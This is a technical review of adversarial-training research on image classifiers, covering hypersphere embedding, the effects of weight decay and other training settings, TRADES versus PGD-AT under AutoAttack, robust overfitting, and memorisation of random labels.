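AutoAttack gives much the same result. With HE, Pang and colleagues reported 53.16% for a WRN-34-10 and 53.74% for a WRN-34-20, which they called the best result then available without extra training data. They didn't report a plain PGD-AT network with the same weight decay, so these scores can't show what HE added. The nearest comparison is the Rice network, also a WRN-34-20, which scores 53.42%. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) describes a faster and slightly stronger attack that lowered the HE network's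 score to 53.67% and the Rice network's to 53.33%. The HE network was therefore robust, unlike the MMC network that fell to zero, but only about as robust as a network without HE.

Black-box results in the 2020 paper had already suggested this. The paper ran SPSA with the gap to the nearest rival class as its loss instead of cross-entropy. After 80 iterations, PGD-AT had 65.67% accuracy and the HE version had 65.97%.

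### The ablation and the ImageNet tests

The same problem affects the experiments meant to show which part of HE matters. Under PGD-20, plain PGD-AT scored 53.97%. Normalising only the features gave 54.46%, and only the weights 53.93%. Normalising both gave 58.95%, and adding the margin raised this to 59.36%.

The two normalisations appear to work well together and poorly apart, but the five-point jump may be mostly an effect of the test. If only one set of vectors has a fixed length, the network can lengthen the other and keep its scores large. The scores are confined to the range from −1 to 1 only when both are normalised, which is exactly when the standard attack starts to spread its effort. Repeating the ablation with a scaled attack would have settled this, but the paper reports it only with ordinary PGD.

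Accuracy depends considerably on the scale and margin used in training. For TRADES with HE, raising the scale from 1 to 15 lifted PGD-20 accuracy from 50.33% to 62.02% but cut clean accuracy from 89.34% to 84.88%. At a scale of 20, both figures dropped, to 57.51% and 77.67%. Compared with no margin, a margin of 0.2 raised PGD-20 accuracy by about 1.7 points, while a margin of 0.5 lowered it by about four. These robustness scores come from ordinary PGD, so the best settings against a stronger attack might be different.

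On ImageNet, Pang and colleagues combined HE with FreeAT, a cheaper form of adversarial training that uses each gradient computation to update both the image and the weights. The limit was 4/255:

| Network | Clean, FreeAT | Clean, with HE | PGD-50, FreeAT | PGD-50, with HE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.28% | 61.83% | 31.39% | 39.85% |
| ResNet-152 | 65.20% | 65.41% | 35.87% | 42.60% |
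| WRN-50-2 | 64.18% | 65.28% | 35.38% | 43.47% |
| WRN-101-2 | 66.15% | 66.37% | 38.23% | 45.04% |

Gains of seven or eight points would be remarkable if they held up, but they were tested only with PGD-10 and PGD-50, with no adaptive version and no AutoAttack. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an attack on raw cosines would spread its weight far more thinly than on CIFAR-10. If the nearest wrong class had a cosine of 0.3 and the rest averaged about 0, the nearest would get roughly 0.1% of the weight.

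Some of the ImageNet improvement appears even without an attack. With HE, clean accuracy rose for all four networks, and the ResNet-50's average accuracy on images with blur, fog and similar damage rose from 28.22% to 30.04%. On the damaged version of CIFAR-10, HE barely changed PGD-AT's accuracy, which went from 77.23% to 77.29%. HE may well help an ImageNet classifier a little, but we can't tell from these tests how much robustness it adds.

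### Re-tests and later angular losses

Two later papers trained or re-tested HE networks and reported both PGD-20 and AutoAttack. One is by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*. The other is by Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-Based Regularizations*. The table gives the change in robust accuracy, in points, when HE is added:

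| Source | Data and network | Training | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRADES | +6.22 | −0.20 |
| Xu and colleagues | SVHN, ResNet-18 | TRADES | +6.04 | +1.08 |
| Xu and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | TRADES | +0.31 | −1.11 |
| Fakorede and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | PGD-AT | +3.40 | −0.15 |
| Fakorede and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | TRADES | +4.86 | −0.95 |
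| Fakorede and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | PGD-AT | +2.91 | −0.34 |
| Fakorede and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | TRADES | +2.75 | −0.55 |

HE improved the PGD score in all seven comparisons and lowered the AutoAttack score in six. Neither paper's comparison is neutral, since each proposes a rival loss and its researchers had little reason to tune HE carefully. Fakorede and colleagues may also have copied some of their CIFAR-10 baseline figures instead of measuring them again, since these match the 2020 paper to the last digit. The AutoAttack scores are new, though, and the pattern is very similar in both papers.

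Xu and colleagues traced the high PGD accuracy to the rescaling of the outputs. They showed that multiplying a TRADES network's outputs by a constant can greatly change its accuracy under PGD. Their alternative keeps the ordinary outputs, adds the scaled cosine loss with a weight of 0.2, and builds the training attack from scaled cosines. Across four kinds of adversarial training and two architectures on CIFAR-10, the effect under AutoAttack ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 0.9. On SVHN, all four kinds improved by 0.9 to 2.3 points.

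An angular margin separates classes in feature space, which isn't quite what robustness requires. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) defines the margin as the distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary. Several methods try to enlarge that distance directly, which is difficult. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that one earlier method moved images away from a boundary point that wasn't the closest, so it didn't directly increase the margin. Another method, the MMA training of Gavin Ding and colleagues, had a reported robust accuracy of 47.18% on CIFAR-10 and 41.51% under AutoAttack. In adversarial training, though, the angular margin applies to attacked images, so the model is trained to classify them correctly by some margin even at the worst point the training attack has found.

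Fakorede and colleagues thought HE had made too little use of the angles. Their Angular-AT drops the margin, keeps $s=15$ and adds two penalties to the loss on adversarial examples:

$$\mathcal{L}+\alpha\,(\theta'_y)^2+\beta\,\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max_{j\ne i}\cos\angle(W_i,W_j)$$

The compactness term, weighted by $\alpha=0.55$, penalises the angle $\theta'_y$ between the attacked image's feature and the vector for its true class. The separation term, weighted by $\beta=0.48$, pushes each of the $K$ class vectors away from its nearest neighbour, towards the even spacing built into MMC.

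On CIFAR-10 with a WRN-34-10, Angular-AT scored 63.28% under PGD-500 and 52.69% under AutoAttack. Plain PGD-AT scored 51.83% and 51.80% in the same table. Angular-AT's gap of more than ten points between the two attacks suggests that ordinary PGD is a poor test of networks trained this way. Under AutoAttack, Angular-AT beat PGD-AT by 0.9 points but lost to plain TRADES, which scored 53.06%. On CIFAR-100, it beat TRADES by 25.32% to 24.65%.

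The compactness term alone raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.97% to 53.10%, about level with TRADES. Adding the separation term raised the PGD-500 score by 1.8 points but lowered the AutoAttack score by 0.4.

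## 2020 to 2021: how much training settings alone change robustness

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that plain adversarial training (PGD-AT) could match TRADES, which had looked like a clear advance in 2019, without any change to the loss. They trained a PGD-AT network on CIFAR-10 and saved its weights shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. With those weights, the network had 56.8% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. Adversarially trained networks overfit badly if training continues, and by the end of training the network had fallen to 48.6%. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, it also fell, from 55.9% to 49.4%. They concluded that early stopping could match almost every recent improvement on PGD-AT.

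Pang and colleagues noticed that early stopping couldn't be the whole explanation. The TRADES code already stopped early, at epoch 76 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), just after its learning rate dropped at epoch 75. Even without early stopping, the PGD-AT network of Rice and colleagues was much more robust than the original by Mądry and colleagues, so something else in the newer training code had to be helping.

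Pang and colleagues compared the code for TRADES with that of Rice and colleagues and found that the two used different amounts of weight decay (a penalty that pulls weights towards zero), different random starting points for PGD, and different batch-normalisation modes during the attack. They estimated that such small differences could change robust accuracy by about five points, more than most new methods claimed to add.

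They then collected the settings of 21 papers on adversarial training for CIFAR-10. Nine used a weight decay of 0.0002, eight used 0.0005 and four used 0.0001. Batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256 images, training length from 30 to 300 epochs, and the highest learning rate from 0.01 to 0.3. Only TRADES and the paper by Rice and colleagues stopped training early. The group's own MMC paper, also among the 21, used the lowest weight decay and a batch size of 50. So anyone who compared a new loss with another team's published score was also comparing two sets of settings.

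### Two studies of the same question

Pang and colleagues published *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* in October 2020 and presented it at ICLR in 2021. They fixed a baseline for PGD-AT and changed one setting at a time, mostly on a ResNet-18 and a WRN-34-10. The baseline used batches of 128 images, a weight decay of 0.0005 and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which carries part of each weight update into the next. Training ran for 110 epochs, with the learning rate starting at 0.1 and dropping tenfold at epochs 100 and 105. They kept the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with the best accuracy under PGD-10 from each run, and also tested most of these checkpoints with AutoAttack.

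Gowal, Qin and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) worked on the same question independently that autumn. For *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, they trained more than 150 networks, most of them variations on a WRN-28-10. Their baseline ran for 200 epochs, with learning-rate cuts at epochs 100 and 150. They tested with two of AutoAttack's four attacks plus a multi-targeted attack. This combination gave almost the same scores as the full AutoAttack on networks where they could compare the two.

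Gowal and colleagues took more care to account for chance. They trained two networks for each setting and used 1,024 images separate from the test set to choose between the networks and between checkpoints. They trained the baseline ten times, and its robust accuracy averaged 50.80%, with a spread of 0.23 points. Rice and colleagues had chosen checkpoints by their scores on the test images, which slightly inflates the results. Pang and colleagues don't say which images they used to choose checkpoints, and they repeated only one configuration, training a TRADES network five times.

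### Weight decay

Weight decay adds a term to every update. For a weight $w$, learning rate $\eta$ and decay $\lambda$, the update without momentum is

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\Big(\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}+\lambda w\Big)$$

so each step removes a small fraction of the weight. At a learning rate of 0.1 and the usual momentum of 0.9, a weight that the loss left alone would halve in about three and a half epochs with $\lambda=0.0005$, and in about eighteen with $\lambda=0.0001$.

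Pang and colleagues got these results for PGD-AT with the three values in common use:

| Network | Weight decay | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0001 | 86.21% | 49.74% | 47.58% |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0002 | 86.73% | 51.39% | 49.03% |
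| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | 86.97% | 57.57% | 53.26% |

On the WRN-34-10, raising weight decay from the lowest value to the highest increased AutoAttack accuracy by 5.8 points but barely changed clean accuracy, so clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem with the lower values. (The gap of more than 7 points in the paper's abstract was measured under PGD-10.) Doubling the network's width at a fixed weight decay added about one point at most.

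Networks with less weight decay learned faster at first and began to overfit sooner. Pang and colleagues therefore tried cutting the learning rate for the two lower weight decay values just before overfitting began, at epochs 40 and 45. Clean accuracy then matched that of the network with a weight decay of 0.0005, but robust accuracy was still worse, so badly timed cuts don't explain the whole difference.

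The gain was smaller in fast forms of adversarial training. Raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added 3.5 points to PGD-AT on the WRN-34-10, but only 1.1 points to FastAT, which trains against one-step attacks, and 1.4 points to FreeAT. The FastAT and FreeAT runs lasted 15 and 24 epochs, so the networks may have had less time to overfit.

The DeepMind results don't match this pattern. With a WRN-28-10, Gowal and colleagues got nearly the same robust accuracy at a weight decay of 0.0001 (50.72%) as at 0.0005 (50.80%). Accuracy was still 50.44% at 0.001, but it fell to 49.34% at 0.00005, to 45.74% with no weight decay, and to 47.61% at ten times the standard value.

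Both teams first cut the learning rate at epoch 100, so the timing of that cut can't explain the disagreement. Their networks differed in depth, and they used different software, forms of momentum and ways of choosing a checkpoint. Neither team investigates the conflict, although each cites the other's paper. The safest reading is that the 5.8-point difference is specific to one training setup, where low weight decay was very harmful, and that 0.0005 is a sensible choice in both. Readers therefore can't correct an old result by adding a fixed number of points for its weight decay. For example, the adversarially trained MMC network, which scored 43.48% under AutoAttack, may have lost several points to its weight decay of 0.0001, or almost none.

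Before either study, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) argued in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* that weight decay was a better defence than adversarial training. On a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, they combined weight decay with well-chosen starting weights and reduced the error under a large FGSM attack from 99% to 59%. They also pointed out that shrinking all of a linear classifier's weights by the same factor doesn't move the decision boundary, so small weights alone can't explain the improvement. For deep networks on CIFAR-10, the evidence from 2020 favours adversarial training. Gowal and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 45.74% robust accuracy with no weight decay, and the best weight decay setting added only five points.

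### Batch size, optimiser and smaller settings

Batch size also seemed to matter a lot. With the learning rate fixed at 0.1, the WRN-34-10 scored 56.60% under PGD-10 with batches of 128 images, 52.90% with 256 and 50.17% with 512. Raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size increased the last two scores to 56.09% and 55.49%.

Weight decay may also explain some of this. Training on batches of 512 for the same number of epochs takes a quarter as many updates, so at a fixed learning rate the decay acts a quarter as often. That is equivalent to a weight decay of 0.000125 at the usual batch size, and 50.17% falls between the scores for 0.0001 and 0.0002 in the table above. Batches of 256 correspond to a decay of 0.00025, and their 52.90% also fits the table. Scaling up the learning rate restores the lost decay. Fewer updates could hurt in other ways too, and Pang and colleagues didn't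 vary the two settings together, but the close match makes batch size look like less of a separate cause.

The remaining changes had these effects on AutoAttack accuracy, in points relative to the baseline. A range covers the several versions of a setting that Pang and colleagues tried:

| Change to PGD-AT | ResNet-18 | WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, 0.1 to 0.4 | +0.25 to +0.73 | +0.51 to +0.81 |
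| Softplus instead of ReLU | not reported | +0.51 |
| Batch normalisation in eval mode | +0.24 | −0.26 |
| Warmup of the learning rate | −0.39 to −0.14 | −0.44 to −0.06 |
| Warmup of the perturbation limit | −0.34 to −0.03 | −0.49 to −0.13 |
| Adam instead of SGD | −4.47 | −5.67 |
| AdamW instead of SGD | −6.12 | −6.40 |
| Stopping the training attack early | −2.55 to −1.91 | −2.75 to −2.00 |

Adam and AdamW, two optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight, did much worse than SGD. Pang and colleagues tried each at only one learning rate, with a schedule developed for SGD, so better tuning might close some of the gap. Small variations on SGD made little difference.

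Warmup means starting the learning rate or the attacker's limit at zero and raising it steadily over the first 10 to 20 epochs. All twelve versions scored below the baseline, each by less than half a point, so warmup is at best unnecessary here.

Pang and colleagues warn that label smoothing, which gave gains of half a point or more, can also mask gradients. They therefore ran PGD on the ResNet-18 for 1,000 steps with ten restarts, using the Carlini–Wagner loss. At a smoothing level of 0.2, accuracy rose from 50.55% to 50.90%, half the gain they had seen under AutoAttack. Gowal and colleagues found no pattern, with a level of 0.1 lowering accuracy by 0.5 points and 0.2 raising it by 0.5.

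The activation function is the non-linear step between layers. The standard choice, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero, which leaves a sharp corner at zero. Softplus rounds off that corner. Smoothing helped small networks most. With TRADES, a ResNet-18 gained 1.4 points under AutoAttack, while the wide networks gained 0.1 points or lost a little. Gowal and colleagues found that softplus did slightly worse than ReLU, but SiLU, another smooth function, did 0.6 points better, so smoothness alone doesn't predict the result.

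Batch-normalisation layers rescale the numbers inside a network using a mean and a variance. In train mode they take these from the current batch, and in eval mode they use stored averages. If PGD builds the training attack in train mode, every intermediate attack step also changes the stored averages that the network will use later. Pang and colleagues recommend eval mode for building the attack because, across six architectures, it raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed AutoAttack accuracy by no more than 0.34 points either way.

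Gowal and colleagues varied some settings that the Tsinghua group had left alone, and a few mattered more than anything else in their study except removing weight decay. A learning rate that falls smoothly along a cosine curve, which is common in ordinary training, gave 47.49% robust accuracy, compared with 50.80% for one that drops in sudden steps. Training for 50 epochs gave 47.25%. Using four attack steps per image instead of ten gave 47.91%, and using sixteen gave 51.31%, so more attack steps improve robustness somewhat but slow training.

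### Changes that only look harmless

The last row of the table covers three schedules that allow the training attack fewer steps at first. One of them had already looked harmless under PGD-10 on the ResNet-18, and the WRN-34-10 results are similar. With one schedule, the WRN-34-10's clean accuracy rose from 86.07% to 88.81% and its accuracy under PGD-10 fell only from 56.60% to 56.41%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 2.4 points. All six combinations of schedule and network lost between 1.9 and 2.8 points under AutoAttack.

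At DeepMind, Gowal and colleagues saw a similarly misleading gain when they replaced cross-entropy in the training attack with a margin loss, the gap between the true class's score and the highest score among the other classes. The resulting model scored 0.9 points higher than the baseline under 40 steps of PGD but 2.0 points lower under the stronger tests.

MART, a 2020 loss that gives misclassified images extra weight, produced the most extreme case. One very large network trained with it on additional images had 71.08% accuracy under PGD-20 but 60.63% under the stronger attacks. A weak test therefore introduces error beyond that from unmatched training settings, and both errors can easily favor the same method.

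### The recipe and a retrained TRADES

From these results Pang and colleagues put together a recommended setup for CIFAR-10:

- batches of 128 images and SGD with momentum
- a weight decay of 0.0005
- batch normalisation in eval mode while building attacks
- no warmup
- an architecture with residual connections, which let a layer's input skip past it
- optionally, label smoothing of 0.1 to 0.2 and a smooth activation function

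The gains from individual settings did not simply add up, so the recommended recipe is a reasonable default but not the best combination in the paper's results. On the WRN-34-10, PGD-AT with softplus and label smoothing of 0.1 reached 53.01% under AutoAttack in train mode, the best result for that network. Switching to the recommended eval mode lowered accuracy under attack to 52.21% without improving clean accuracy.

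As a check, Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES, changing only the weight decay, from 0.0002 to 0.0005. On a WRN-34-20, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 50.59% to 54.39% and clean accuracy from 85.48% to 86.43%. This put TRADES, a method from early 2019, back in first place among AutoAttack leaderboard results that didn't use extra training data, ahead of the group's own hypersphere embedding at 53.74%.

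The size of that gain depends on the starting point. On the WRN-34-10, tested at a limit of 0.031, the network that Zhang and colleagues had released scored 53.08%. When Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with its original weight decay, they got 51.85%. Their five networks with the new weight decay averaged 54.28%, which is 2.4 points above their own rerun but 1.2 points above the released network that people had been using. The 1.2-point gap between the rerun and the released network must come from chance or some other difference in training.

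TRADES is also more robust than PGD-AT when both are trained with the same settings. With weight decay at 0.0005 and batch normalisation in eval mode, it led by 1.9 points under AutoAttack on the WRN-34-10 and by 1.3 points on the WRN-34-20. Gowal and colleagues, who stopped both methods early, found a lead of 1.1 points. In 2023, Fakorede and colleagues published AutoAttack scores that were 1.3 points higher for TRADES on a WRN-34-10. So Rice and colleagues' claim that early stopping erases the difference, which they based on PGD, doesn't hold under stronger attacks.

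TRADES is more robust than PGD-AT, but its clean accuracy is one to two points lower. Gowal and colleagues showed that PGD-AT can make a similar trade if the training attack is allowed to exceed the limit used in testing. With a training limit of 9.6/255, PGD-AT reached 51.81% robust accuracy, almost the same as standard TRADES at 51.91%. But TRADES also improved, to 52.80%, when its training limit was raised to 8.8/255. About one point of the original gain of nearly ten points seems to come from the TRADES loss itself.

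### Hypersphere embedding at equal weight decay

Pang and colleagues had left hypersphere embedding (HE) without a plain PGD-AT baseline at the same weight decay, 0.0005. Later runs by five of the same researchers supply one:

| Network | PGD-AT | PGD-AT with softplus and label smoothing | PGD-AT with HE |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 52.19% | 53.01% | 53.16% |
| WRN-34-20 | 53.26% | 53.66% | 53.74% |

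HE leads the plain baseline by 1.0 points on the smaller network and 0.5 points on the larger one. Its leads over PGD-AT with two generic tricks are 0.15 and 0.08 points, which are too small to be meaningful. On the WRN-34-20, HE's clean accuracy is 85.14%, lower than the plain baseline's 86.97%.

The same HE network would have scored 4.4 points higher than PGD-AT trained with a weight decay of 0.0002, and 6.7 points higher than PGD-AT trained with 0.0001. Both comparisons would have used the right attack and the same architecture.

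Even at equal weight decay, the scores are hard to compare because they come from separate papers. The HE paper describes training for 100 epochs with learning-rate cuts at 75 and 90, while the baselines ran for 110 epochs with cuts at 100 and 105, and other settings may differ. Each score also comes from a single run. If the spread of 0.23 points that Gowal and colleagues measured is typical, the difference between two single runs would vary by about 0.33 points by chance. A half-point lead could easily be luck, while a one-point lead probably isn't but could still come from the schedule. In later re-tests, HE lowered AutoAttack accuracy in six of seven comparisons, which makes it more likely that the loss added little or nothing.

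### How far ordinary improvements could go

Gowal and colleagues went further than finding a good baseline. They also looked for techniques that were common in ordinary training but that few people had tried with adversarial training. The most useful was weight averaging, which keeps a second set of weights $\theta'$ that slowly follows the trained weights $\theta$:

$$\theta'\leftarrow\tau\,\theta'+(1-\tau)\,\theta$$

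The network uses $\theta'$ at test time. With $\tau=0.9975$, each update moves the average 1/400 of the way towards the current weights, which smooths out recent fluctuations. Averaging raised robust accuracy from 50.80% to 52.31%, a slightly larger gain than switching to TRADES gave. The averaged network also stayed near its best accuracy for about 25 epochs, so it mattered less exactly when training stopped. Gowal and colleagues note that another team independently found the same benefit at about the same time.

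They then combined weight averaging, TRADES, SiLU and batches of 512 images. A WRN-34-20 trained this way on CIFAR-10 alone reached 56.86% accuracy under AutoAttack, 2.5 points above the retrained TRADES and 3.1 above HE on the same architecture. A much deeper WRN-70-16, with 267 million weights instead of 186 million, reached 57.20%, only 0.3 points higher.

The four changes gained 1.1, 1.5, 0.6 and 0.9 points when measured separately on the smaller WRN-28-10, or 4.1 in total. Combined on the WRN-34-20, they beat plain PGD-AT by 3.9 points under the same attacks, so the gains added up almost completely, unlike those in *Bag of Tricks*. Some of the individual figures are probably slightly too high, because each is the best of several values, but the combined result doesn't depend on them. Of the four changes, only TRADES came from research on robustness.

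Pang and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not carry over to other data, since they ran every experiment on CIFAR-10. The DeepMind recipe was also tested on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where a WRN-28-10 had 56.83% robust accuracy with the full recipe, compared with 50.08% with early-stopped PGD-AT. That is a larger gain than on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't show which parts of the recipe were responsible, and neither team repeated its one-at-a-time experiments on a second dataset.

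Gowal and colleagues also trained their baseline with 500,000 additional photographs that an ordinary classifier had labelled. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 50.80% to 56.71% with the batch size unchanged, and to 58.41% with larger batches. The added photographs raised robust accuracy more than the four changes to the training recipe combined. With both, the WRN-70-16 reached 65.88%.

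## 2020 to 2022: robust overfitting and the memorization of random labels

Early stopping closed most of the robustness gap between PGD-AT and TRADES, but it wasn't clear why stopping early was necessary. Adversarially trained image classifiers get worse on new images when training goes on too long, which rarely happens with ordinary classifiers. While looking for the cause, researchers in Zhu's group asked how much an adversarially trained network can memorise.

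### The pattern and the remedies

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images jumps just after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, and then falls for most of the remaining training. Over the same epochs, robust accuracy on the training images keeps climbing. Rice and colleagues named this pattern robust overfitting and found it on all four datasets they tried. These are robust accuracies on test images under PGD:

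| Data | Limit | Best epoch | End of training | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

For ImageNet, they continued training a network that other researchers had released. Its accuracy varied by about nine points over the last few epochs, so the size of that fall is uncertain.

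Lowering the learning rate more gradually gave smoother curves, but the networks still overfitted and their best accuracy was lower. Making the network wider improved its robustness, as it usually improves ordinary accuracy. At every width, though, the network was much less robust at the end of training than at its best.

Rice and colleagues then tried the usual cures for overfitting on a ResNet-18, each at its best setting:

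| Remedy | Best epoch | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| Weight decay | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout (blanking out a square of each training image) | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 extra images labelled by a classifier | 59.8% | 52.9% |

Early stopping reached 53.1% when Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point with 1,000 images held out from training, and 53.3% when they chose it with the test images, so using the test set inflated the result by only 0.2 points. None of the remedies matched early stopping by the end of training, and only the extra images clearly raised the best score. With those images, accuracy swung by about four points between epochs instead of falling steadily, so the researchers attributed most of the gap in the last row to variance.

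### Fitting random labels

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, borrowed a test from research on ordinary networks that replaces every training label with a random one. The images then don't predict the labels, so a network that fits the training set must have memorised it. Ordinary networks do this easily. Adversarial training makes it harder, because the network has to give the same arbitrary label to an image and to every altered version the attacker could produce. If two similar images have different labels, the decision boundary has to pass between their two sets of altered versions.

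The researchers trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT and with TRADES. With true labels, both methods reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the training images. With random labels, PGD-AT failed to converge, while TRADES again came close to 100%. The table gives the TRADES results, with robust accuracy measured under PGD-10:

| Labels | Data augmentation and weight decay | Training, clean | Training, robust | Test, clean | Test, robust |
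|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | no | 99.73% | 99.65% | 77.53% | 37.47% |
| True | yes | 99.50% | 97.28% | 84.26% | 49.16% |
| Random | no | 99.80% | 99.55% | 9.79% | 0.15% |
| Random | yes | 99.25% | 69.62% | 9.67% | 0.24% |

A standard wide network therefore has enough capacity to memorise 50,000 arbitrary labels and still predict them under PGD-10 attack. The paper doesn't report AutoAttack results for these runs, so a stronger attack might change some of these predictions. Dong and colleagues concluded that common regularisers don't significantly affect this ability. However, data augmentation and weight decay together cut robust training accuracy on random labels by 30 points, so they at least slowed memorisation.

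The difference between PGD-AT and TRADES also appeared on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with two other architectures and under a different norm, although TRADES didn't reach 100% on SVHN. At a limit of 16/255, TRADES could still fit random labels. At 32/255, neither method could, but neither could fully fit the true labels either.

### Why PGD-AT fails to converge

PGD-AT could not fit random labels with larger networks, one-step attacks, other optimisers or different learning rates. It could fit them when the attacker's perturbation limit was reduced to 1/255, but not at 2/255 or above.

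Dong and colleagues traced the problem to the loss function. TRADES has a separate term for clean images, and in the first 25 epochs the network began to memorise those images while its robust accuracy stayed flat. It later learned to predict the same labels under attack. PGD-AT trains only on attacked images, so the network has to memorise the labels and learn to resist attacks at the same time.

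Their theorem concerns how suddenly the training gradient can change. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss on a clean image and $\mathcal{J}$ the loss on its worst allowed version. Suppose that moving the image a given distance changes the gradient with respect to the weights by at most $K$ times that distance. Then for any two sets of weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$,

$$\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal{J}(\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{J}(\theta_2)\|\le\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\|+2\varepsilon K$$

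The adversarial example lies within $\varepsilon$ of the clean image, so its gradient differs from the clean one by at most $\varepsilon K$. These differences can point in opposite directions at the two sets of weights, which gives the $2\varepsilon K$ term. When the two sets of weights are nearly the same, the clean gradients nearly match, but this term remains. After a tiny update, the worst-case adversarial example may be quite different, so the gradient can change abruptly.

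An upper bound allows such jumps but doesn't show that they happen. TRADES also has a bound of this form with a different constant, so the theorem alone can't explain why one method works and the other doesn't. The experiments give better evidence. When Dong and colleagues nudged an untrained network's weights in a random direction, the PGD-AT gradient changed abruptly, while the TRADES gradient changed more smoothly. During training, PGD-AT gradients on the same images were also less consistent from one epoch to the next than TRADES gradients.

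They then tried a blended loss, $(1-\gamma)\mathcal{L}+\gamma\mathcal{J}$, and raised $\gamma$ gradually from 0 to 1. The blended loss equals the PGD-AT loss at $\gamma=1$, and the network fit the random labels by the end. PGD-AT therefore has a solution on random labels, but training with its loss from the start doesn't reach it. The result is consistent with the explanation based on unstable gradients, though starting with an easier task might help for other reasons.

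Even with true labels, PGD-AT didn't converge at a very large perturbation limit of 64/255, while TRADES reached about 50% accuracy on the training images.

### Complexity measures that fail the test

A complexity measure assigns a trained network a number meant to predict its generalisation gap, the drop from training accuracy to test accuracy. Networks trained on random labels are a good test of such measures. Their robust accuracy is high on training images and close to zero on test images, so a useful measure should be higher for them than for networks trained on true labels.

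Dong and colleagues checked four measures. One multiplies the layers' spectral norms,

$$\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{margin}}}\prod_i\|W_i\|_2$$

where $\|W_i\|_2$ is the most that layer $i$ can stretch a vector and $\gamma_{\text{margin}}$ corrects for the scale of the outputs. Another adds up the sizes of the weights. The other two describe the shape of the loss: how sharply it curves as the image changes, and how flat it stays as the weights move in a random direction.

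Flatness with respect to the weights was the most reliable of the four measures. The other three sometimes rated networks trained on random labels as simpler than those trained on true ones. The paper doesn't explain why. For the spectral norm, a likely reason is that the measure multiplies the worst cases of all the layers, and there may be no single image that triggers all of them, so the product can be a poor guide to how the network behaves near real images.

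### From random labels to real ones

With true labels, a network can fit its training set by learning what cats look like, by storing individual pictures, or by doing both. *Memorization in deep learning*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), gives Vitaly Feldman's definition for separating the two. An image's memorisation score is the probability that the network labels it correctly after training with it, minus the probability that it does so after training without it.

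A randomly labelled CIFAR-10 image that a network has fitted scores about 0.9, because a network trained without it would still guess the label a tenth of the time. An easy photograph of a cat might score close to zero. Dong and colleagues did not retrain networks with images left out, so their experiment shows how much a network can memorise but doesn't measure how much it memorises when the labels are real.

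Other results in the paper are also reasons not to read too much into random labels. When only some of the labels were random, test accuracy peaked before the network had fitted the wrong ones, so the network learned shared patterns first. The ability to fit random labels also doesn't predict robust overfitting. PGD-AT can't fit them at the usual limit, yet with true labels its accuracy under AutoAttack fell 6.2 points between its best and final checkpoints. TRADES can fit them, but its accuracy fell only 2.1 points. Perhaps PGD-AT can memorise awkward images in real data because it has already learned the easier ones and its training has stabilised.

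### One-hot labels as noise

A one-hot label gives the true class a probability of 1 and every other class 0, which pushes the network towards complete confidence. Some images naturally lie close to a decision boundary, and an attack can move them closer still. If an attack has altered an already ambiguous image of a cat, 60% cat and 40% dog may be a better label than 100% cat. Late in training, the network memorises the one-hot labels of such images anyway. Dong and colleagues argued that this causes robust overfitting by making the network less robust on new images.

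They offered two main pieces of evidence. First, robust overfitting disappeared when the attacker's limit was small, as it should if labels become less suitable the further an attack moves the image. Second, the same images were hard for separately trained networks. For two networks that differed only in their random seed, Kendall's rank coefficient between the training losses was 0.85, where 1 means identical rankings. Ignoring ties, this means that 92.5% of image pairs had the same order of difficulty in both networks. For two different architectures, the coefficient was 0.78.

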